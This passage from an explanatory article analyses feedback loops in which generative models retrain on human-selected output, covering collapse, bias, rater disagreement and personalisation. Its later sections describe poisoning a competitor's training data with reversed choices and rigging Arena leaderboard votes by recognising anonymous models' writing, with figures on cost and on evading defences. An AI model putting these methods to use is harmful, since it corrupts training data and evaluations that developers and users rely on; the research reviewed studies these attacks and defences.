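The second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it predicted, but the class shares still grew more uneven over the rounds. Classifiers are more confident about some classes than others, so rewarding confidence indirectly favours those classes. The same thing happened in the portrait example, where a preference for blurred backgrounds raised the share of women.

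The individual images didn't necessarily get worse. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose in every experiment. But in these two, a standard measure of the distance between the generated and real collections worsened sharply, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven classes. Someone checking images one at a time could have missed the problem.

The third experiment again used confidence as the reward, but real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

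### How reference data limits the loop

Reference data can be real data or samples from the first model. If chosen samples make up a share s of the training mix, then

new model = (1 − s) × reference data + s × chosen samples.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loop can move from the reference data. In terms of s, it is

KL divergence ≤ log((1 − s) / (1 − s × K)),

and it holds only if s is below 1/K. With a pool of four, chosen samples must make up less than a quarter of the mix. The limit is 0.41 if they make up 10%, and 1.39 if they make up 20%.

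The condition comes from the fact that one round of selection can make a sample at most K times as common. Suppose a sample is already c times as common as in the reference data. After the next round, it is at most

(1 − s) + s × K × c

times as common. If s × K is below 1, this growth levels off. If s × K is 1 or more, the proof gives no limit, but the loop may still settle.

The loop was stable in the CIFAR-10 experiment with real photographs, even though the experiment probably falls outside the guarantee. Ferbach and colleagues don't give the pool size, but if they kept one image from each pool of 20, the guarantee would apply only if chosen images made up less than 5% of the mix, and they made up a third.

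The proof is cautious because it assumes that a favourite can grow by a factor of K in every round. In practice, a favourite gains less as it becomes common, because it increasingly competes with its own kind. A formula from Wei and colleagues gives the point where the loop settles for a very large pool, to which the guarantee never applies. For the three kinds of image, the results are as follows (rounded):

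| Reference data in the mix | Plain | Good | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 7% | 6% | 88% |
| 50% | 31% | 24% | 44% |
| Two-thirds | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Any fixed share of reference data keeps every kind of image in the mix, but 10% leaves very little variety. With two-thirds, people still get some of what they like. The mean weight settles at 2.26, up from 1.90 in the reference data. (Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum for this gain, which in the example guarantees a mean of only 1.95.)

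Using samples from the first model as reference data keeps the loop from drifting far from that model, but it also preserves the model's errors, which only real data can correct.

### When people come to like what they see

These results assume that the raters' taste stays the same from round to round. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues extended the theory to raters whose taste changes with exposure. They represent taste as a list of numbers for how much the raters like each feature of an image. After every round, this list moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output, so if the model draws more cats, the raters come to like cats more.

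If raters' taste stays fixed, the kind of sample they like best always takes over the output. If their taste changes and there is no reference data, the loop can end up producing only one sample, which could be any of them, and the raters will have learned to like it. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. Their proof covers only loops that start close to that outcome, where one sample already makes up more than half of the output and the raters' taste nearly matches it.

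The loop ran on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, again with a classifier and simulated choices. When the raters started with a preference for planes, planes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When they started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead.

This experiment provides little evidence about the effect of exposure. The raters' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had 82% of its weight. Raters with a fixed taste for planes would probably have produced a similar result. Lock-in still occurred when adaptation was faster or slower, and the speed mainly affected how quickly the preferences drifted.

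When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to even regardless of which class the raters first preferred. The theory guarantees the same outcome for any initial preference if there is enough reference data. With the experiment's settings, this guarantee would require chosen samples to make up less than one in 10 billion of the training mix, but they made up one in ten. Wei and colleagues describe the constants behind this condition as worst-case values.

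They also showed that a developer can save money by choosing what goes into the reference data. In their test, photographs of frogs, horses, ships and trucks cost much more than photographs of planes and cars, and they aimed to keep each of the four more expensive classes at 8% or more of the output.

| Reference data | Share of the mix | Cost per round | Lowest protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
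| Equal numbers of every class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers of every class | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen to protect the four classes | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix cost about a third less than the equal mix that also met the goal. It concentrated on the classes at risk, so it used fewer reference photographs, though each one cost more.

Whether real taste changes in this way is uncertain. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and the previous section described raters' liking for familiar text. But people also get bored, and if raters tired of whatever the model produced most often, their changing taste would slow its spread instead of speeding it up.

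### When models train on each other's output

Developers often train one model on another's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples. Orca is a language model fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DALL·E 3 is an image generator trained on captions that another model had rewritten.

For a single model with fixed raters, more selection means a higher reward. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. A small example illustrates how. Suppose a caption model and an image model form a loop, and raters like vivid captions, which tend to leave out detail. Less detailed captions lead to duller images, and duller images lead to less vivid captions. Measured as changes from a loop without the extra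 selection, each round gives

vividness = 1 + 0.8 × previous detail,

detail = −1 + 0.5 × previous detail.

Raters choose vivid captions in every round, but the captions end up less vivid. In the first round, vividness rises by 1 and detail falls by 1. In the second, vividness is only 0.2 above where it would have been, and by the third it is 0.2 below. The loop settles with vividness down by 0.6 and detail down by 2.

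In Zhang and colleagues' own example, which uses captions and images, extra selection also lowers the reward at the equilibrium. However, repeated training would never reach that equilibrium because the feedback between their two models is too strong. Part of any deviation from the equilibrium grows by 64% with each full cycle. Extra selection can lower the reward even without this flaw, as it does in the smaller example, where the loop settles.

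Zhang and colleagues' general theorem assumes that both models use enough real data and that each model has a single best solution for any training set, with the error rising steadily away from it. Large neural networks don't meet the second condition, so they also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. They trained two image generators, using a formula based on hue to favour warm colours for one and cool colours for the other.

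Each training set was half real photographs and half chosen images. Zhang and colleagues then added 2,000 more chosen images to the warm-colour model's set, raising the share of chosen images from 50% to 60%. This raised the model's reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool-colour model, but lowered it in a setting where more than 30% did.

This is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the chosen images included some from a model with the opposite taste, so adding more of them brought in more cool colours. A developer could avoid much of the harm by having the model's own users choose all the images. The caption example is harder to fix, because its raters share one taste and the harm comes from a trait they weren't considering.

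The gains from selection can also fail to carry over from one task to another. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, each entirely on data from the other. Each model improved, as measured by its own reward, on the kind of text it had trained on, but hardly changed on the kind it was supposed to handle.

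Models can exchange data without all of them collapsing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. Collapse spreads from models that receive no data from a stable source. Orca, for example, learned from other models, but its training becomes a loop only if those models train on Orca's answers. Wei, Zhang and Zhang add that sharing synthetic data makes models more alike, though their theory includes no human choices. Switching to another generator may therefore give users less additional variety.

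### Growing bias without selection

Repeated retraining can also strengthen a bias when nobody selects among the samples. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model rewrite the biographies, keeping the first 30 tokens of each, and trained it on the result. They repeated this for five rounds.

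After each round, Proskurina and colleagues tested the model on real biographies by having it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each of the 28 professions, then combined the differences into one figure.

| Measure | Before the loop | After 5 synthetic rounds | After continued training on human text |
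|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap (percentage points) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 12.6 |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 42.1% | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| Perplexity on its training text | 16.1 | 10.6 | 12.0 |

The change was much larger for some professions. The model was 9 points more accurate for female nurses than for male ones before the loop, and 43 points more accurate after it. For attorneys, the accuracy gap in favor of men grew from 21 points to 49.

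The control model, which kept training on the original human-written biographies, lost most of the same general knowledge, so much of that loss came from repeated training on a narrow subject. The gender gap didn't grow in the control, which suggests that the synthetic text caused the increase. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a stricter control, giving the comparison model fresh real text in every round instead of the same text again.

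Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias rose while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved. But they measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on. Synthetic text tends to be more predictable, so a lower figure doesn't mean the model had become better at predicting human writing. The first round better supports their claim that bias appears before other damage, because the gap had already risen to 15.8 while the knowledge score had barely moved.

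The gap didn't grow steadily in every version. When the model wrote new biographies after reading three real ones, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, the model's knowledge score was about the same as random guessing. The damage was milder when each round started training from an earlier model instead of the latest one. After five such rounds of rewritten biographies, the gap was 17.9 and the knowledge score was 39.1%.

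In the theory of selection, if raters have no preferences and the model learns perfectly, every sample stays as common as before. This growth in bias must therefore come from imperfect learning or from how the model generated its text. One possible cause is the sampling temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely and could strengthen common associations a little each time. Proskurina and colleagues ran the loop only at that temperature, so they can't tell whether it was the cause. In a loop with selection, the raters' biases would add to this drift or work against it.

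### How closely real training resembles these loops

Most of the theory assumes that each round's data replaces the previous round's. In practice, old images and texts stay online, and developers keep their old datasets. Suppose the developer in the three-kind example keeps the original data and adds an equally large set of picks each round. With a very large pool, striking images make up 54% of the data after five rounds, instead of 95%. Their share would still rise slowly towards 100%, because the original data makes up less of the total with each round.

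Studies of ordinary model collapse suggest the same. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping old real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse, but also one in which feedback loops harmed minority groups most. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training.

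Developers also interrupt the loop on purpose, as Krea does by keeping AI-generated images out of pretraining. Meta's repeated rejection sampling for its Llama models is closer to a deliberate loop. But Meta updated the reward model for Llama 2 along the way, whereas the basic theory assumes a fixed reward.

None of the experiments in this section had people choosing in every round. A classifier or a hue formula gives the same image the same reward in round 1 and round 20, but people get tired, disagree and notice when every picture looks alike. They might reject an oversaturated image that a formula keeps rewarding, or start choosing the image that looks least like the others.

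The CIFAR-10 loops run with a classifier also differ from the web in that their pools mixed planes, cats and ships, so one class could displace another. When each pool comes from a single prompt, as on Midjourney, selection would first make the images for that prompt more alike. The balance of subjects would change mainly through what people ask for and which pictures they post.

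## Whose preferences win when raters disagree?

Suppose equal numbers of photo fans and drawing fans judge three images. Image A is a fashion photograph, B is a minimalist drawing, and C is a polished illustration that everyone finds fairly pleasant. Their rewards are as follows:

| | A (photograph) | B (drawing) | C (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo fans | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Drawing fans | 0 | 3 | 2 |

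When people compare C with A, photo fans choose C 27% of the time and drawing fans 88%, so C wins about 57% of comparisons overall. It beats B by the same margin, and A and B tie. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores C 0.30 higher than the other two, so a developer who keeps the top-scoring image always keeps C.

If raters see all three images at once and pick one, A and B each get 37% of the picks and C gets 26%. C drops from first to last even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. An image can win pairwise comparisons because it is almost nobody's least favourite, while picking one of three favours images that more raters rank first.

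Pooled pairs also hide the disagreement. A single group that gave A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 0.30 would produce the same results in pairs. But it would pick C from all three 40% of the time, so the 26% shows that there are two groups. A project that collects only pairs needs to record who made each choice to detect them.

The better result depends on how people use the generator. If it produces one image per request, always making C gives everyone a reward of 2, while making A and B equally often gives everyone an average of 1.5. But if it shows four candidates per request, an equal mix of A and B will include a given person's favourite 94% of the time.

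### When an owner and the public both select

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a retraining loop with two selectors. A model's owner picks samples, trains the next model on them and releases it. The public then keeps some of that model's output, for instance by sharing or upvoting it, and these samples join the data for the next round. Each side chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with its own fixed rewards.

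In the paper, the outcome depends on how much the owner's and the public's favourites overlap. If both have the same favourites, only those survive, as they would with a single group of raters. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. For example, if the owner likes forests and beaches best and the public likes beaches and cities best, the loop ends with only beaches.

Falahati and colleagues warn that agreement creates an echo chamber and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary for variety. In this case, though, their own result suggests that agreement could have preserved variety, because both forest and beach images would have survived if both sides had liked them best.

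The third outcome occurs when the two sides share no favourites. According to the paper, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public influences only which of them become common. If the photo fans own the model and the drawing fans are the public, only A should remain.

The selection formula gives a different answer. In a very large pool, the owner's selection multiplies each image's share by exp(owner's reward), apart from rescaling, and the public's multiplies it by exp(public's reward). If both sets of picks feed into the next model, a full round multiplies each share by

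exp(owner's reward + public's reward).

The total reward is 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so C takes over. The order makes no difference, because multiplying by the two factors gives the same result either way.

A would take over if the owner discarded everything else, or if the public's picks never reached the training data. The paper assumes that each new model exactly matches the owner's latest selection. Taken literally, this assumption would leave the public with no influence, even over which of the owner's favourites survive.

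The paper also states that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. But if the owner selected as though A had a reward of 5, A's total would rise to 5 and A would beat C. The owner would then get an image it values at 3 instead of one it values at 2.

The experiments don't settle whose preferences win. In one, the owner and the public preferred separate circles on a plane, and the surviving points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. But the total reward is equally high at the near edges of both circles, so this result is consistent with both the formula and the theorem.

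In another experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote sentences for an owner who preferred short ones and a public that preferred five or six words. The average length settled around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would satisfy the owner if the preference was three to four, but would be a compromise between the owner's range and the public's if it was one to three.

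### Three goals in conflict

*The Alignment Game* also includes an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' favourites differ, the loop can't achieve all of these at once:

- Coverage: images that only one side likes best keep a share of the output, for both sides.
- Equal influence: swapping the two sides' preferences doesn't change the result.
- Independence from the start: the final mix doesn't depend on what the first model produced.

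In the example where both sides select from very large pools, the loop ends with only C whenever the starting mix includes it. The two sides have equal influence, but neither side's favourite survives. If the starting mix doesn't include C, A and B have the same total reward, so both survive and their shares never change. A model that starts with 80% photographs in that case will always produce 80% photographs.

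The theorem assumes that the original data eventually makes up a negligible share of the training data. Suppose instead that half of every round's data comes from an original mix with equal shares of A, B and C. With very large pools, C settles at about 55%, while A and B keep 22% each. This restores coverage, but the developer's choice of original data now affects the result.

Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that fixed tastes are also a strong assumption. If people come to like what they see, as in the loops that Wei and colleagues studied, an owner could gradually win the public over. Members of the public also have different rewards. Some may prefer photos and others drawings, so their votes can favour A, B or C depending on how a website collects them.

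### When each pick follows one group's taste

The outcome changes if each image has to please only one group. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, published in May 2026, Falahati and colleagues analyse a loop in which every pick uses one of two reward functions. A share q of the picks follows one group's taste and the rest follow the other's. In a very large pool, each image's share is multiplied by

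q × exp(r₁) / average of exp(r₁) + (1 − q) × exp(r₂) / average of exp(r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards and the averages are over the current model's output. The table compares this loop with the one in which both groups select in turn. Both start with equal shares of the three images, and q is one half.

| Rounds | A and B, both groups select | C, both groups select | A and B, one group per pick | C, one group per pick |
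|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% each | 33% | 33% each | 33% |
| 1 | 21% each | 58% | 37% each | 26% |
| 3 | 5% each | 91% | 43% each | 15% |
| 5 | 0.7% each | 99% | 46% each | 8% |

When only one group makes each pick, C disappears and A and B end up with half each. If the generator makes only A and B, any starting mix that contains both leads to the same even split. This achieves coverage, equal influence and independence from the starting mix, although *The Alignment Game* says that no repeated Bradley–Terry selection can achieve all three. The impossibility seems to come from requiring every sample to pass both groups' selection, rather than from Bradley–Terry selection itself.

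Both favourites survive only if, among other conditions, no compromise is too popular. When A and B each make up half the output, each has an average weight of (20.1 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 across the two groups, while C's is 7.4. If both groups gave C a reward of 2.4 instead of 2, its weight would be 11.0, and C would replace both favourites.

The paper's simulations show a similar switch. The model kept producing points near both groups' favourite points when these were far apart, but produced points in between when the distance fell below about 2.

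The groups must also care enough about the difference between their favourites. Falahati and colleagues define "leakage" as the support that each group's picks give to the other group's favourite. When leakage is low, each favourite's share approaches the share of picks its supporters make, but higher leakage gives the majority's favourite more than that share.

Suppose a minority makes 30% of the picks and the generator produces only A and B. In a very large pool, the minority's favourite settles at 28% if each group prefers its own favourite by 3, but at only 7% if that preference is 1.

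A minority's preferences have less influence when raters choose from small pools. If a minority makes 20% of the picks and the reward gap is 3, its favourite image keeps 17% of the output when pools are very large, but eventually disappears when each pool has four images. With pools of four, one round of picks can make an image at most four times as common, which isn't enough to offset the majority's choices when only one pick in five favours it.

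Falahati and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, again using a classifier to supply the rewards. They measured variety with entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common.

| Share of picks for each preference | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.04 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.79 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.10 |
| 20% for each of five | 1.69 |

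A 30/70 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.04, so nearly all the images belonged to one class and the smaller group had almost no effect. Several preferences can keep a loop's images varied, but in this experiment two did so only when their shares were fairly close.

### Is the result a fair bargain?

Falahati and colleagues describe the final mix as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of each side's gain over what it would get without a deal. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that represents that side's bargaining strength.

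Here, "no deal" means that the other group's favourite takes over completely. If A makes up a share α of the output and B the rest, photo fans get an average reward of 3α and drawing fans get 3(1 − α). Both would get 0 without a deal, so the solution maximises

(3α)^q × (3(1 − α))^(1 − q).

The maximum is at α = q. With equal bargaining strength, A and B each get half the output, and the loop settles at the same split.

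However, this comparison only includes mixtures of A and B. Always producing C would give both groups 2 instead of 1.5, so C would be the Nash bargain over all three images. The loop reaches the best bargain between the two favourites, but it can still discard a compromise that everyone would prefer to the mixture.

The exact match also requires almost no leakage and roughly constant rewards across all the images in each group's favourite region. Falahati and colleagues let q represent either a group's size or a decision about how much influence it should have. The mathematics doesn't determine which to use, so someone still has to decide whether a group with 5% of the users should make 5% of the picks.

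### FLUX.1 Krea and the case for one taste

Krea has argued that developers shouldn't try to combine different tastes at all. It designed its 2025 model, FLUX.1 Krea, to avoid the "AI look" of shiny skin, bright colours and blurred backgrounds. In an explanation quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea said that large and varied groups of raters help with goals that have a correct answer, such as anatomy, legible text and following the prompt. It called mixing tastes in aesthetics "almost adversarial".

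Krea gives the example of one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Training a model to please either one would be easy, but a model trained on their merged choices has too little direction to please anyone. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's post, describes mixed tastes as producing simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

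Krea instead got its preference data from people who understood the look it wanted, according to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*. Before the preference stage, the company fine-tuned the model on fewer than a million images that matched its standards.

Pooling raters' choices could plausibly make images bland. Suppose photo fans give a photographic style a weight of 2, drawing fans give it −2, and both give smooth textures 0.5. In pooled pairs that differ only in style, photographs win half the time, so the reward model learns to ignore style. Smooth images win 62% of the time in both groups, so the model rewards only smoothness. A generator trained heavily on those rewards will make everything smooth, even though both groups cared much more about style.

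But pooling ranks C, the bland compromise, first only if its reward is above 1.5, the average reward of A and B. If both groups gave C a reward of 1 instead of 2, it would win only about 43% of comparisons with A or B, and a pooled reward model would rank it last.

Naming a style in the prompt can also settle many disagreements. A person who wants a minimalist drawing can ask for one, and raters with different tastes may then agree on which drawing is best. Pooling raters' choices does the most harm when the prompt leaves the style open.

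FLUX.1 Krea's success is only weak evidence for using like-minded raters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. Black Forest Labs has an interest in this result because it makes the FLUX models. The tests also suggest that Krea's chosen taste appealed to other people. That would be harder to explain if people's tastes differed too much to combine.

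A fair test would be to train copies of one model on equal numbers of choices, with some copies using choices from like-minded raters and others using choices from a mixed group. Comparing FLUX.1 Krea with other FLUX models isn't a fair test, because they differ in too many other ways.

Using only one group's taste also leaves some people worse off. If photo fans make all the choices in the opening example, drawing fans get A, which they value at 0, instead of C, which they value at 2. If another company builds a model for drawing fans, everyone can get their favourite. *the rise of opinionated models* predicts more of these specialised models as the cost of training on preferences falls.

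Krea now puts more emphasis on stylistic range. In the Krea 2 report, Lee and colleagues criticise image generators for settling on a narrow set of default styles, and aim to let users steer between many styles with prompts and reference images. However, all of the human preference data for Krea 2 still came from in-house annotators.

### Learning each person's taste

A developer can also keep everyone's choices and learn a different reward for each person. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) score each image on 50 shared features and calculate

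reward for one person = sum of ((shared weight + personal adjustment) × feature score).

If most people like a feature, its shared weight might be 0.5. Someone who dislikes it might have an adjustment of −1.2, which makes their own weight −0.7. Training penalises large adjustments, so the weights of someone who has made only a few choices stay close to the shared ones.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding back 50 choices from each. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of these choices, compared with 69.5% for shared weights. Personal weights helped regardless of how much data a user had, including for users with only 11 to 20 training choices.

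Part of the gain may not reflect stable taste. Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so their weights may partly describe the kinds of pictures they ask for. Pick-a-Pic also carries the preferred image into the next comparison, so some answers would have been easier to predict if comparisons from one prompt ended up in both the training and test data.

The personal rewards then guided Stable Diffusion 3.5, without retraining it, by adjusting the random noise each image starts from. GPT-5.5 preferred the personalised image to the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. It judged from a profile it had written using ten of the user's past choices, and the users themselves did not rate the new images. General image-quality scores hardly changed, which suggests that the images hadn't simply become better for everyone.

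*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with about 15 people rating each image. It used them to train a model called PAMELA to predict individual ratings. For a new user who has rated 15 images, PAMELA finds the five training users with the most similar taste and combines what it learned about them.

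PAMELA correctly ordered 66.3% of image pairs for new users, only 2 percentage points more than HPSv3, which gives each image one score for all users. PAMELA did worse on pairs that people ranked in opposite orders, where a single score for everyone can do no better than chance. It ordered 61.4% of those pairs correctly for people in its training data and 55.2% for new users. Some of its errors were on near-ties, since its overall accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers counted only clear differences in rating.

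They then used each reward model to choose among rewritten prompts and asked people to compare the resulting images without telling them how each was made. The study included 7,650 comparisons, covering 18 prompts and images tailored to six users. The last column shows the chance of winning, calculated from the published scores with the standard Elo formula.

| Image tailored to | Score | Chance of beating the original |
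|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Another user's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Nobody (the original) | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3's pooled reward | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 | 37% |

Images tailored to the viewer did best, but images tailored to someone else achieved almost half of the improvement. Much of PAMELA's advantage over HPSv3 may therefore not come from personalisation. PAMELA was also trained on images from newer generators, and optimising for HPSv3 often made images look oversaturated.

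A wrong guess about someone's taste can be worse than a compromise. In the opening example, giving a person the right favourite is worth 3 and the wrong one is worth 0, so personalisation beats the compromise, C, only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. PAMELA's 61.4% on contested pairs would fall short. Showing both A and B would avoid having to guess.

Another approach is to build a reward model for a whole group. Maerten and colleagues did this by averaging what PAMELA had learned about people of similar age, and found that images optimised for younger users were more saturated. But age is only useful if it predicts taste, and people who prefer photos could be the same age as people who prefer drawings. Grouping people by their past choices would separate these tastes more directly.

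The reward model in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers the criteria a person seems to use from a few of their past choices, then evaluates new images by those criteria. This doesn't require grouping users or training separately for each one. Stating the criteria in words could also let people correct them.

All these methods require developers to keep a record of each person's choices. Bai and colleagues warn that these records, and the weights learned from them, can reveal sensitive information, and that personalisation may reinforce a user's biases. A dataset that stores only pooled choices avoids the privacy risk, but developers can't later use it to separate raters who prefer photos from those who prefer drawings.

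## Can the choices be faked?

Raters who click without looking weaken selection, but they don't push it in any particular direction. False choices can do more harm when the raters making them share an aim, or when many raters copy their choices from the same language model.

### False choices by a rival's users

Suppose a company hires people to use a competitor's image generator and pick the images real users would like least. If the competitor trains on its users' picks, its next model will suit real users less well. Wei and Zhang simulated this rivalry. They assumed that both companies' customers have the same taste, so the attacker can learn what the competitor's users like by studying its own customers.

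In the CIFAR-10 test, the reward was 10 for planes, 9 for cars and so on down to 1 for trucks, so a model that drew all ten classes equally often would average 5.5. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and a reward model helped select half of them for retraining. The attacks reversed 20% of the recorded choices.

| Recorded choices | What the model came to produce | Average reward after one round |
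|---|---|---|
| All honest | More and more planes | 6.36 |
| 20% reversed at random | A fair share of planes and cars, but results varied between runs | Not given |
| 20% reversed to do the most harm | Mostly horses, ships and trucks | 5.47 to 5.65 |

One round of targeted false choices cancelled most of the gain from honest ones. The reward kept falling in later rounds, although the images didn't look much worse. A test with 100 classes gave similar results.

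Surprisingly, a fifth of the choices could outweigh the rest. The formula for two groups of raters predicts that very large pools would have given about 80% planes and 20% trucks if the picks had gone straight into the training set. The reward model probably explains the difference, because a false choice can change its scores for many more images than the two in the pair.

Wei and Zhang also prove that the mean weight keeps rising if the false raters tend to favour the same samples as real users. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two groups have opposed tastes.

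Adding a limited amount of real data didn't defend against the attack. It moved the mix of classes back towards the even split in the real photographs, but not towards the mix users wanted. Zhao and colleagues prove that reference data makes a loop stable when rewards change slightly, but a stable loop can still settle on the wrong mix.

The simulation gives the attacker an advantage, because it assumes the attacker knows what share of the false choices will reach the competitor's training data. A real attacker might not know this.

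### Votes on public comparison sites

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a popular website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. A high rank is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to cheat.

Arena reveals the chatbots' names only after each vote, but voters can recognise a chatbot by its writing. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated false votes on an offline copy of Arena containing 1.7 million real votes.

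*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar simulations and found that a false vote can help a model even when that model isn't one of the two being compared, for example by lowering the rating of a model just above it. The newest measurements are in *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models.

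| Simulation | False votes | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 322 | Fifth place to fourth |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,127 | Fifth place to first |
| Huang and colleagues | 381 | 129th place to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 | Up two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | Up as many as 20 places |

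A few votes can reverse the order of neighbouring models because these models are often nearly equal. On Arena's scale, a model rated 5 points above another should win only 50.7% of their comparisons. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can also change the top of a ranking.

Larger sites are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to their size. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be over 100,000 votes. Its code and search rankings are closer in size to the dataset Fleisig and colleagues tested.

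People can also skew a ranking without casting a false vote. If a model's supporters mostly ask questions it handles well, their honest votes will raise its rank. In one simulation, extra comparisons in Hungarian moved a model from 33rd to 18th. Adding copies of other models changed the mix of opponents and raised some models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

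All these results come from simulations. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

### How well do the defences work?

By early 2025, Arena was using bot protection, limits on how often people could act, and checks for suspicious users. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles designed to be easy for people but hard for programs. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, but it invites people to vote as often as they like.

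These measures make cheating more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that manipulating a site with no protection would cost about $440, almost all of it for building the program that recognises the models. They don't think any defence could stop a well-funded attacker who hires enough people.

Min and colleagues tested several defences. Temporarily ignoring users who kept giving the same answer removed 80% of the gain from one simple kind of attack, but attackers could avoid this by varying their answers. Statistical tests for unusual voters became much less reliable when attackers mixed in ordinary votes.

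Another defence discarded votes that contradicted a confident prediction, but the strongest attacks still gained at least six places. This filter can also distort honest data. If people prefer model A to model B 75% of the time, the filter may discard every honest vote for B and make A appear to win every time.

Fleisig and colleagues tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest gain from adding copies then fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

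### When votes become training data

A false vote affects a generator only if a developer trains on it. Pick-a-Pic collected votes to use as training data, while Arena's main purpose is to rank models. However, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the company shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the models' developers "to help them improve their models".

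Arena also publishes some of its data, which other developers can train on. In LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025.

Developers can also collect prompts and preferences when Arena sends questions to their models, according to The Decoder's report on a 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. OpenAI and Google models accounted for 61.4% of the data. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data improved its ranking, though it did slightly worse on outside tests.

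A few thousand false votes would probably affect a large training set less than they affect a ranking. The 3,127 votes that moved a model from fifth place to first were only about 0.2% of the 1.7 million in the simulation. But that model had only 47,703 votes. If its developer trained only on comparisons involving that model, about 6% of the choices would be false.

### Raters who let a language model answer

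Paid raters can save effort by asking a chatbot for the answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write summaries. It estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model.

More recent results vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave people a five-minute survey in July and August 2025. They suspected 84% of the 49 people on MTurk of using a language model, but only 8% of the 50 on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

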